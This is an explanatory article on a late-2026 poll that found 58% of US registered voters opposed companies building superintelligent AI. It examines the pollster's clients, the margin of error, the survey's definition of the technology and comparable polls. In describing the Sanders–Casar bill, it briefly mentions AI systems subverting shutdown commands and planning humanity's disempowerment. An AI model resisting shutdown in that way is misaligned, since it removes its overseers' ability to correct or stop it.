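# The October 2026 survey finding that 58% of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI

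## Who ran the survey and what its sample can show

In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters about superintelligent AI, by which it meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. It found that 58% opposed companies building such AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it if it were built. Nicole Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported both figures for the technology news site Tech.co on October 30, four days before the midterm elections, and suggested that such fears could affect the vote.

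Meta and OpenAI have both said they intend to develop AI well beyond the best human performance, as Bryson Gillette told respondents in an earlier survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). According to Mousicos, the Trump administration had largely backed away from regulating AI at the federal level. The 58% figure is therefore useful to one side of a current debate, which is a good reason to ask who produced it and what a sample of 1,000 can show.

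The firm also ran the survey at the end of a month when AI risk was drawing heavy public attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described a surge of public attention to AI risk in its newsletter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month. Axios later named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who had backed the call. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Voters who had followed any of this may have given more worried answers than they would have in a quieter month. The firm ran the survey only once, so the results can't show what share of voters was already opposed in August.

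### The firm and its clients

Bryson Gillette is a consulting firm based in California and Washington, D.C. Its founder, Bill Burton, was a spokesman for Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and then for the White House in Obama's first term. The firm sells strategic communications, media relations, advertising and political campaign work, and its research practice, BG Insights, runs surveys and focus groups. A partner agency, BG Advocacy, does the lobbying. Lindsey Mears, whom Tech.co calls the firm's lead researcher, is a senior director at BG Insights. The firm's staff page lists Mears's specialties as message development, audience segmentation, viability testing and reputation management, for clients that include unions, energy and finance businesses, government and ballot campaigns.

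Unlike a university polling institute, a firm of this type does much of its research for clients who want to know which arguments work on which audiences, and the public never sees most of that research. The firm needs the same skills as a neutral pollster but has different incentives, mainly about what to ask and what to release.

The firm, Bryson Gillette, is openly Democratic. Bill Burton launched it in 2020, and the committee that runs Democratic campaigns for the House of Representatives paid it more than $350,000 in 2024, according to *Top Dem Operative Bill Burton Behind PR Campaign for Facebook Whistleblower*, an article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. *The Latest*, on the firm's own site, includes a June 2020 post about "the Dumpster Fire That is Trump's Campaign". This party lean gives only a weak reason to expect a tilt in a survey about superintelligent AI,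 because people in both parties oppose the technology. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, drew signatories from both sides when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The opening lines of its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), name Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, as well as Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser.

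The firm's past work involving technology companies is more relevant to the result. It handled publicity for Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked company documents in 2021. According to USENIX's biography *Emily Schwartz*, a member of the firm's staff led that work, including preparing Haugen for her television appearance and testimony. The Washington Free Beacon reported that in 2025 the firm promoted a book by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, and that Burton has compared Facebook to the tobacco companies that hid the harm their products did. Several biographies on the firm's staff page describe work in "tech reform" or "tech accountability", and one of them mentions work with families who say AI has harmed them. But one vice president's biography lists "leading technology companies" among past or present clients, without naming any.

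The firm had at least one client with an interest in AI, the Center for Humane Technology, which paid it $753,328 over two years. Tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file a yearly return that lists their five best-paid outside contractors above $100,000. Siviq's *Bryson Gillette LLC*, a compilation of those returns, lists ten nonprofit clients that paid the firm about $4.6 million in total over several years. The Center was the second largest of these. The largest was an association of charter schools, at just under $1.1 million, and most of the others work on schools, elections or economic policy.

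The center began as a critic of social media and now also works on AI. In its return for the year to June 2025, reproduced by Siviq, the center says that it aims to make sure technologies "such as AI and social media" serve humanity and that it has increased its work on AI education and policy. Bryson Gillette was its best-paid contractor that year, receiving $435,104 for communications, about 7.5% of the center's total spending. Nothing in the return connects that money to opinion research.

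The firm has a closer link to the Future of Life Institute, which published the firm's survey of 2,000 US adults on advanced AI in October 2025. In that survey, 64% wanted AI far beyond human ability either never developed or developed only after proof that people could control it. The institute gave its own account of the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It also pays for advertising in favor of government oversight of AI. Combs (2026) described that campaign, part of an $8 million push by activist groups, in *'Protect what's human'*. The institute uses polls as campaign material too, and the headline on its call for a prohibition ends with the statement that a poll shows Americans do not want superintelligence.

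The firm's staff page suggests that it has done other work on AI safety. Research director Nicole Kozlowski lists advising clients on AI safety, among other causes. Emily Ching, who works on the firm's surveys, and two colleagues in advertising and communications also list AI safety, and one of those two has made campaigns on it for nonprofits. The page does not name the clients for any of this work.

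It is unconfirmed who paid for the 2026 survey. An advocacy group may have commissioned it, or the firm may equally have paid for it itself, since publishing a newsworthy poll a few days before an election also advertises its research practice. Tax records cannot settle the question, because Siviq's data on the firm stop at tax year 2024 and nonprofits have yet to file the returns that would cover a payment made in autumn 2026. Even those returns might not show the payment, since an online survey of 1,000 people can easily cost less than the $100,000 at which a nonprofit must name a contractor. A company that bought the survey would not file such a return at all.

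If an AI safety group did pay for the survey, that would suggest where to look for faults but wouldn't show that there are any. Although respondents choose their own answers, a sponsor can influence how the firm defines the technology, what respondents read just before the question, the order of the questions, and whether the results are published. The decision to publish is the hardest to check from outside. A client could test a dozen questions and release only the two most striking results, which would give the public a slanted picture even if both were reported accurately.

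Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey offers mixed evidence of how fairly the firm polls for a client or publisher with a cause. Before asking for opinions, the firm told respondents that developing AI beyond human ability was controversial, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. It then had them rate six possible benefits and six possible risks of such AI. That is fairer than many advocacy polls. But the firm also told respondents in the introduction that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. That forecast is contested, and it is alarming to read just before giving an opinion. Whether the 2026 questionnaire had a similar introduction is unconfirmed.

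Comparing the survey with similar questions asked by pollsters without a stake is a better check than looking at the client list. CBS News and Quinnipiac University, neither of which sells communications work to AI campaigners, both ran polls that same month. CBS News published its poll as *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These results make it hard to believe that Bryson Gillette manufactured public worry with loaded questions. But worry about AI and opposition to building it are separate opinions, so polls that find worry don't confirm the 58% figure for opposition.

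### Registered voters and likely voters

The 1,000 people in the Bryson Gillette survey represent the country's registered voters, whether or not they go on to vote. Election pollsters often prefer to survey people they judge likely to vote in the coming election, usually based on what respondents report about their plans and past voting.

Registered voters and likely voters differ a good deal in a midterm year. Marquette Law School's *Supreme Court Poll* (2026), which began in late July, surveyed about 1,075 adults, of whom 886 were registered and 573 counted as likely voters. If nearly all the likely voters were registered, about a third of the registered voters in that sample were not counted as likely to vote.

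The 58% figure describes registered voters, not all American adults or the people who cast ballots on November 3. Opposition among those who cast ballots may have been a little higher, though this is a guess. In the firm's 2025 survey, the adults who wanted such AI stopped or held back were older than average, and older people vote more reliably in midterms. The difference is probably small, perhaps a point or two.

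The difference between the 2025 and 2026 survey results does not show a trend, even though the same firm ran both at the same time of year. The 2025 survey covered all adults, the 2026 survey covered registered voters, and their questions differed.

### The margin of sampling error

A sample of 1,000 will rarely match the whole electorate exactly. The margin of sampling error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would move a result, usually at 95% confidence. If the true share of opponents were 58% and the firm repeatedly drew 1,000 names at random from the whole voter roll, some samples would come out at 56% and others at 60%. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a share p in a sample of n people, it equals √(p × (1 − p) / n).

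For the headline result this gives

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 1000) = √0.0002436 ≈ 0.0156, or about 1.56 percentage points.

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The standard error here is 1.56 points, so the margin is about ±3.1 points and the range runs from roughly 55% to 61%. For the 61% who expected little or no human control, the margin is about ±3.0 points. The size of the country barely affects the margin, which is why pollsters can use samples of 1,000 for a nation. To halve the margin, the firm would have had to interview 4,000 people.

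This calculation assumes a simple random sample in which every respondent counts equally, but almost no modern poll uses one. Pollsters weight their data so that the sample's proportions match the population's. If a sample has too few people without a college degree, for example, each of them counts as somewhat more than one person and each graduate as somewhat less. Weighting removes some bias but makes the result less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people and so varies more with who happened to be sampled.

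Statisticians measure the precision lost to weighting with the design effect, the factor by which weighting (and any other departure from simple random sampling) multiplies the variance of a result. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is one plus the squared relative variation of the weights. If half the respondents had a weight of 0.3 and the other half 1.7, the relative variation would be 0.7 and its square 0.49, giving a design effect of about 1.5. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 would widen it from ±3.1 points to about ±3.7, the margin for a simple random sample of 667 people.

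The design effect of 1.5 is an assumption, since the firm's weighting in 2026 is unconfirmed, and it may be too low. Two surveys of almost the same size from earlier in 2026 reported margins of error that imply higher values. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) covered 1,007 likely voters in June and gave a margin of 4.2 points, where the simple formula at 50% gives 3.1. Squaring the ratio of those margins gives a design effect of about 1.85. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) covered 1,004 likely voters in February and gave a margin of 4.7 points, for a design effect of about 2.3. Both surveys were weighted by whether people had passed attention checks, as well as by demographics and past vote, which probably accounts for some of the lost precision. Applying these design effects to the Bryson Gillette result gives the following.

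| Design effect | Where the value comes from | Equivalent simple random sample | Margin on 58% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | no weighting | 1,000 | ±3.1 | 54.9% to 61.1% |
| 1.5 | assumed | 667 | ±3.7 | 54.3% to 61.7% |
| 1.85 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 541 | ±4.2 | 53.8% to 62.2% |
| 2.3 | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 435 | ±4.6 | 53.4% to 62.6% |

Even in the last row, the whole range is above 50%. Chance alone could put the majority in doubt only if the margin of error reached 8 points, which would require a design effect of nearly 7, far larger than any in these comparisons. If the sample was otherwise sound, most registered voters would have given the answer that the firm counted as opposition.

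Any margin of error that Bryson Gillette states for the result may be too narrow. For its 2025 survey, the firm published a margin of ±2.2 points on 2,000 weighted interviews, which is what the simple formula gives at 50% with no allowance for the weighting. This practice is common. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), which was also online and had the same number of registered voters as the 2026 survey, reported the simple figure of ±3.1 points, although its pollster described the weighting as light. If Bryson Gillette did the same in 2026, its stated margin will be about ±3.1 points, and the realistic margin will be wider.

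Results by party are much less precise. In a sample of 1,000, a party might supply 350 respondents. If 58% of those opposed superintelligent AI, the simple margin of error would be about ±5.2 points, or ±6.3 with a design effect of 1.5. Because chance affects both groups in a comparison, a gap between Democrats and Republicans in groups of this size would need to exceed about 7 points, or 9 with the design effect, to be distinguishable from chance. Two surveys of 1,000 people can also differ by 4 or 5 points through chance alone, even if they ask the same question and sample the same population.

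### Errors outside the margin

These calculations cover only random sampling error. Non-response can cause a larger error. Most people ignore survey invitations, and the result is biased if those who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. A small difference in response rates is enough. If half of the electorate opposed building superintelligent AI, but 5% of opponents responded to the invitation and only 3.6% of everyone else did, opponents would make up 58% of the sample. Interviewing ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error but leave this bias unchanged. Weighting by age and education would help only to the extent that they explain who responded.

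That example is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that people decide whether to take part based on their views about AI. Pollsters often keep the subject out of the invitation to prevent this. Respondents could still differ from other voters if, for example, people who distrust technology are harder to reach by phone or web panel, in which case the survey would understate opposition.

The margin-of-error formula applies to samples drawn at random from the whole population. Many online surveys instead draw from panels of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, often for small rewards, so the sample depends on whom the panel company recruited. For the 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette combined a panel with text-message invitations and described all respondents as randomly selected, but random selection from a panel can reach only people who joined it. Panels also attract respondents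 who click through for the reward without reading, which is presumably why the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both weighted by attention checks.

Question wording can also change a survey's result. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors AI safety rules, asked voters about banning a local data center. When the alternative was a data center under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was the same data center with mandatory safeguards, 38% did. The 19-point difference is roughly six times the simple margin of sampling error for a survey of 1,000. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* presents the two questions as one ban in two framings.

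Subtracting 19 points from the 58% would be wrong. The voters in that comparison were weighing a ban against a better offer the second time, so part of the shift was a sensible response to a different choice. People also complain about data centers' noise and effect on electricity bills, and they don't have those complaints about superintelligent AI. The comparison does show that a majority of this size can depend on the alternative people have in mind. Someone who opposes companies building superintelligent AI might be comparing that with nobody building it, a government laboratory building it, or companies building it under strict rules.

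Polls on pausing AI research differed by less. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause, while the polling company YouGov had found between 58% and 61% with various wordings. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the gap. In its survey, 20% of people took a neutral position and 4% did not know. The gap of 7 to 10 points, between competent pollsters with no obvious reason to mislead, is probably a fairer guide to the uncertainty around the Bryson Gillette figure than the 19 points from the data center question. It is still two or three times the textbook margin of error. If the Bryson Gillette survey overstated opposition by 8 points, the true figure would be 50%.

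How much of this applies to the 2026 survey depends on details that have not been checked: the exact question, the answer options, the survey mode, the weighting and the party breakdown. Mousicos links to the firm's own report, which is the place to look for them. The answer options are worth checking first. If respondents could only choose support or oppose, the 58% will include some people who leaned only slightly toward opposing. If they could also choose neutral or unsure, and 58% still chose to oppose, the result is stronger evidence of opposition than its margin suggests.

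## What the survey meant by superintelligent AI

According to Mousicos, Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", with scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. Respondents needed a definition because politicians were using "superintelligence" in more than one sense that month. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the usual meaning, a theoretical AI more capable than artificial general intelligence, which would itself equal human reasoning. It also reports that President Trump had just told the U.N. General Assembly that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. Without a definition, a voter who had learned the word from that speech could have thought the question was about ChatGPT.

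Whether respondents read only this short definition or a longer description is unconfirmed.

### Smarter than which humans

The phrase "smarter than humans" could mean smarter than the average person, the best expert in each field, or all of humanity working together. These standards are far apart. An AI that knew more chemistry than the average person would be about as good as a first-year student, while one that could outdo all the world's chemists combined would soon make most of the field's discoveries.

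Some survey writers do specify the comparison. *High-level machine intelligence*, part of an earlier survey of the US public by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, defined the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median human does a task better than half of people and worse than the other half. GovAI also told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury.

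"Nearly everything" allows exceptions without limiting their number or importance. "Smarter" suggests that only mental work counts, so an AI that could not repair a sink might still qualify. An AI that outdid every scientist but could not reliably read a clock face is a less clear case.

The three examples suggest that the firm meant difficult work that people do over months, rather than quick tasks such as translation. But each covers both harmless and alarming activities. Strategy could mean planning a company's next product or a military campaign, and persuasion could mean getting a patient to take medicine or manipulating an election.

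The definition also does not specify whether the AI acts on its own. An AI could plan military campaigns better than any general but do so only when asked. A respondent could reasonably support building that system and oppose building one that pursued its own plans.

### Other definitions

Many later writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition. Under this definition, quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of experts, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human mental performance in almost every field that matters. Bostrom did not specify which humans either, but "greatly" sets a higher bar than Bryson Gillette's "smarter", which an AI could meet by a small margin.

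Bryson Gillette was more precise in its 2025 survey, which described two kinds of AI to respondents separately. "Expert-level AI" meant systems that pursue complex goals on their own and match skilled experts at many kinds of work. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Each description included six or seven examples. Respondents seem to have noticed the difference, since about half expected Expert-level AI within two years and about half expected Superhuman AI within five, according to the Future of Life Institute.

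Of the three examples in the 2026 definition, research and strategy also appear in both 2025 descriptions, while persuasion appears in neither. As Tech.co reported it, the 2026 definition has no medical example, whereas the description of Expert-level AI included diagnosing and treating patients as well as specialist doctors do. The 2026 definition also omits the ability to improve itself and design even better AI systems, which was in the description of Superhuman AI.

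According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Sanders–Casar bill would count a system as superintelligent if it could either beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test is about danger rather than intelligence, so a system that was poor at most things could still meet it.

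Some press coverage suggested that an AI also had to resist being shut down to count as superintelligent. Common Dreams described the banned programs as able to surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down. The sponsors' summary does not include this resistance in its definition. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous capability whose removal a new federal agency would supervise. The confusion may come from a statement by Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, that listed systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would outlaw.

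| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | At how much | Does it act on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | humans, unspecified | nearly everything | not mentioned |
| Bostrom, 2014 | humans, unspecified, by a wide margin | virtually all domains of interest | not mentioned |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025: Expert-level AI | skilled experts, whom it need only match | a wide range of tasks | yes |
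| Bryson Gillette, 2025: Superhuman AI | the best humans, by a significant margin | virtually all cognitive tasks | implied, since it improves itself |
| Sanders–Casar bill, first test | humans, unspecified | most domains or tasks | not mentioned |
| Sanders–Casar bill, second test | nobody | planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | implied at most |

These differences matter when campaigners cite several polls together as evidence that the public opposes "superintelligence". The first test in the sponsors' summary was broader than the one in the later bill text. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That could include an AI no better than a competent professional, which Bryson Gillette's 2026 definition would exclude.

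### Testing the definition on the AI of late 2026

OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, the day Sanders announced the proposed ban. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, Astra might already have met the "match or exceed" test in the sponsors' summary, even if it was not smarter than humans at nearly everything.

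The survey's definition is hard to apply because people make almost no mistakes on many everyday tasks, so an AI can at best match them. Read literally, "smarter than humans at nearly everything" might never be true of any system, however powerful. A more sensible reading is that the AI should be at least as good as people at easy tasks and better at hard ones.

On that reading, the leading models of late 2026 probably don't qualify. They still make mistakes on visual questions that most people find easy, and much human work depends on seeing things correctly. Excelling in one field also doesn't show that they are better than the best people at strategy or persuasion. But someone who compares an AI with the average person, and counts mostly written work, could reasonably conclude that superintelligent AI already exists. That respondent would have been answering about existing products, while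 most others were presumably answering about something still to come.

### What respondents may have pictured

Many respondents had little experience of AI to draw on. In the firm's 2025 survey, 46% of adults used AI tools at least weekly, and 44% had used them minimally or not at all. A person who has used only a chatbot may imagine superintelligent AI as a chatbot that is never wrong, which would be useful and would still respond only when someone typed a question. Someone who knows AI mainly from films may imagine a machine with its own plans.

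For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what kind of AI they had pictured when answering. Most pictured tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some imagined something futuristic and unlike anything they used.

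The answers varied with what people considered. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed, compared with 31% and 39% among those who also thought about effects on society. This difference doesn't prove that what people had in mind determined their answers, although Second Raven treats it as proof. Nobody assigned respondents to think about society, and those who did may have been more worried to begin with. The question also mentioned products and services, which would make most people think of things they can buy.

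Bryson Gillette's definition should have reduced this variation, since "smarter than humans at nearly everything" excludes devices like fitness trackers. Some variation probably remained, because respondents can easily skim a one-sentence definition and answer about whatever the word "superintelligent" suggests to them.

### How the description can change the answer

The examples in a definition suggest what the technology is for. People use strategy and persuasion on one another, often in competition, so an AI that is better at them may seem like a rival, while the example of curing disease would make the same AI seem like a tool. In the 2025 survey, 83% of adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, the highest share for any benefit. That gives some reason to expect the choice of example to matter, but those respondents were rating benefits, so their answers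 can't show how much a medical example would reduce opposition.

Experiments can test whether a description changes people's answers, because researchers assign descriptions at random and compare the answers. The largest effect comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Its respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that the company's largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel or perceive things. Each of three groups had about 250 members of the public. Opposition to the project was 34% in the control group, 60% when the scenario lacked safeguards and 30% when it included them. The 26-point rise from the control group to the group without safeguards is too large to be chance, but the 4-point difference between the control group and the group with safeguards could be.

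Opposition to an advanced AI project can therefore nearly double when its description changes. The experiment is only loosely comparable to the Bryson Gillette survey, because it varied the safeguards rather than the AI's abilities and its scenario involved a machine with feelings. The survey's definition, as Tech.co reported it, did not mention safeguards, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about them.

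Bryson Gillette's definition leaves open whether a superintelligent AI acts on its own. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 US adults, who read about a fictional assistant named Corion. In the first experiment, one group read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, while the other read that it could do neither. Perceived harm from AI was about half a point higher in the first group on a seven-point scale, but support for banning advanced AI developments was not measurably different. Two of the later experiments also varied autonomy and showed the same pattern.

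If that result applies to the survey, adding "and acts on its own" to the survey's definition would have raised the share of voters who expected little or no human control (61%) more than the share who opposed building it (58%). The result may not apply, because Corion did calculations and looked things up, which takes far less ability than outwitting humanity, and the proposed bans covered other technologies, such as AI-enhanced humans.

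Changes of vocabulary seem to have little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), people read several pages about AI written in either human-like terms, such as how models "think", or neutral ones. The choice made little or no difference to their views. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Asking about "robots" instead of "AI" also did not change the answers in an older US survey experiment (GovAI, *Appendix C*). So replacing "smarter" with "more capable" would probably not have changed the 58% much.

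Framing that conveys a judgment can have more effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found more support for AI among people who read about it framed as social progress than among those who read about it framed as a Pandora's box. Bryson Gillette's definition has no such framing, and it is milder than the bill's because it does not mention destroying or disempowering humanity.

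None of these experiments changed only the examples in a definition of superintelligent AI, so it is a conjecture that the words "strategy and persuasion" raised opposition. They could have lowered it by making the technology sound like better business software. The firm could test this by giving half of a new sample the original definition and the other half a version that replaced persuasion with curing disease. With 500 people in each half, the results would have to differ by more than about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance.

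## What opposing it means, and how other polls compare

Mousicos reports that 58% of voters opposed "companies building superintelligent AI". Even if those voters all pictured the same AI, they could have wanted different policies. Someone who wants the technology banned forever could give that answer, and so could someone who would be glad for a government laboratory to build it next year.

### Five meanings of opposition

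Some opponents want a legal ban with no set end date. They think nobody should build superintelligent AI, however good the safety test results look.

Others want a pause that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. For example, a voter might want companies to stop for two years while Congress writes rules, and then resume even if nobody has proved that the AI is safe.

Conditional opposition means opposing the technology until a stated condition holds, usually proof that people can control it. It overlaps with support for a pause that would end once such proof exists, but a pause usually stops work on less capable systems too. Someone can oppose superintelligent AI until it is safe and still want chatbots to keep improving.

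Voters who want slower or regulated development would accept superintelligent AI if companies built it gradually, with outside testing and a regulator that could step in. They might answer "oppose" if they are thinking about how companies work now, or "support" if they are thinking about how companies would work under proper rules.

A voter can also object specifically to companies building superintelligent AI. Someone who thinks no private business should own such a powerful machine might be content for a public laboratory or an international project to build it.

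The question, as reported, does not distinguish between different kinds of opponents. It had no time limit, so the result cannot separate support for a ban from support for a pause. It also had no conditions, so voters who want proof of safety first are counted with those whom no proof would satisfy. Because it mentioned only companies, the answers don't show how many opponents would object no matter who built the AI. At best, the 58% separates voters who are uneasy about companies building superintelligent AI from those who are content with it, and voters who want regulated development could be in either group.

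Anyone writing a law needs more detail than the 58% figure provides. A licensing system for AI companies would satisfy most voters who want regulated development but disappoint those who want a ban, and the 58% may include both groups.

### Polls that separate the five

Bryson Gillette separated some of these attitudes in its 2025 survey by asking adults for their overall position on developing superhuman AI. Thirty percent thought nobody should ever develop it, and about 34% would accept development only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, for a total of 64%. Another 16% were content with normal business development or wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The firm classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

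More than half of the people in that 64% were therefore conditional opponents. The same survey also asked about Expert-level AI, a weaker kind that matches experts. According to the Future of Life Institute, 17% said never and 40% wanted a halt until someone proved it controllable and safe. For AI that far exceeds experts, the share who said never was nearly twice as high, but the combined share was only 7 points higher. Greater capability seems mainly to have turned conditional opposition into outright opposition.

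In another question in that survey, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, so they could support more than one. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until AI was proven safe had 64%. Those shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults supported both. Someone might want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but the overlap means that many people who supported a pause also supported a policy that would let development continue. The 64% who supported a pause and the 64% who said never or not until safe were answering different questions, so the matching figures are a coincidence.

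In its September 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked respondents which of four options came closest to their view of what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A pause had 64% support when people rated it on its own, but less than half that when slowing down was also an option. Many people who will accept a pause apparently prefer something milder. The two surveys were a year apart, and "evaluated" is a lower bar than "proven", but I would not expect either difference to account for such a large drop in support.

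A CBS News poll published on September 18 similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither pollster's finding contradicts the 58%, because both concerned AI in general, and a voter who wants today's companies to slow down may also want superintelligent AI never to be built.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found the highest support for any kind of halt when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. Whether a client paid for the poll is unconfirmed. The results came out a day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most interviews probably took place before that news.

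The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Because the poll asked about both measures at once, a voter who liked the pause but thought a permanent ban went too far had to accept or reject both. Some of the 68% may have mainly wanted a regulator, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of voters want a permanent ban.

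Other pollsters asked only about speed. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, at about the same time as Bryson Gillette's survey. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which avoids the main weakness of panels that people choose to join. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still be happy with where the technology is going.

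In the same poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 63% of Republicans in the Data for Progress poll supported a bill to halt advanced AI development, which is odd because one would expect fewer people to want a halt than to think the pace is too fast. Different samples may explain some of this, but a voter can also think today's pace is fine and still want to rule out superintelligent AI. It is also easier to agree to a proposal that a pollster has just described than to volunteer a complaint.

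Polls differ even on this simple question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters in a September 2026 poll thought AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor was a new organization launched by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a leading target of the AI industry. An Ipsos survey from March 2026, summarized in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), found that 66% agreed AI development needed to slow down and 76% felt that people needed to keep up with AI's advances. At least 42% must have agreed with both, which suggests that many people who want AI to slow down also expect to live with it.

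Of the five attitudes, opposition to companies as the builders is the hardest to measure. Bores's poll found that voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, technology companies ranked fourth among the bodies adults wanted to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. But a voter could want a regulator to decide whether to build superintelligent AI and a company to build it. None of these results shows how many people would oppose superintelligent AI from a company but accept it from a public laboratory.

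The 2025 survey gives some reason to think the number is small. In it, 65% called the concentration of power "in whoever creates technology" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. That worry would apply to a government as well as to a company.

| Pollster | Sponsor or publisher | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Future of Life Institute published it | September 29 to October 5, 2025 | 2,000 adults | 30% never develop superhuman AI; 64% never or not until safe |
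| Data for Progress | client, if any, unconfirmed | September 2026 | more than 1,300 likely voters | 68% support a bill with a pause and a ban, 25% oppose |
| CBS News | CBS News | published September 18, 2026 | Americans | slow AI development, don't stop it |
| AP-NORC | Associated Press and NORC | September 24 to 28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | the university | published September 30, 2026 | adults | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
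| Poll for Alex Bores's organization | the organization | September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | half say too fast |
| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | unconfirmed | late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's own June 2026 survey of likely voters shows how strongly support for stopping AI depends on the alternatives offered. Support for banning a local data center fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards, and this was the smaller of two such effects.

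The AI Policy Institute gave voters pairs of policies and asked which they preferred. One policy would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research proved such systems safe. The institute called this a ban, though it is a conditional pause. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures and security standards for companies, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose those requirements.

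Support for the same policy therefore fell by 42 points between two questions in the same survey. It fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans. At least 42% of respondents chose the ban in one question but not in the other, which is consistent if they prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no rules at all. *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute's report, interprets support for a ban mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI, and there are good grounds for that reading.

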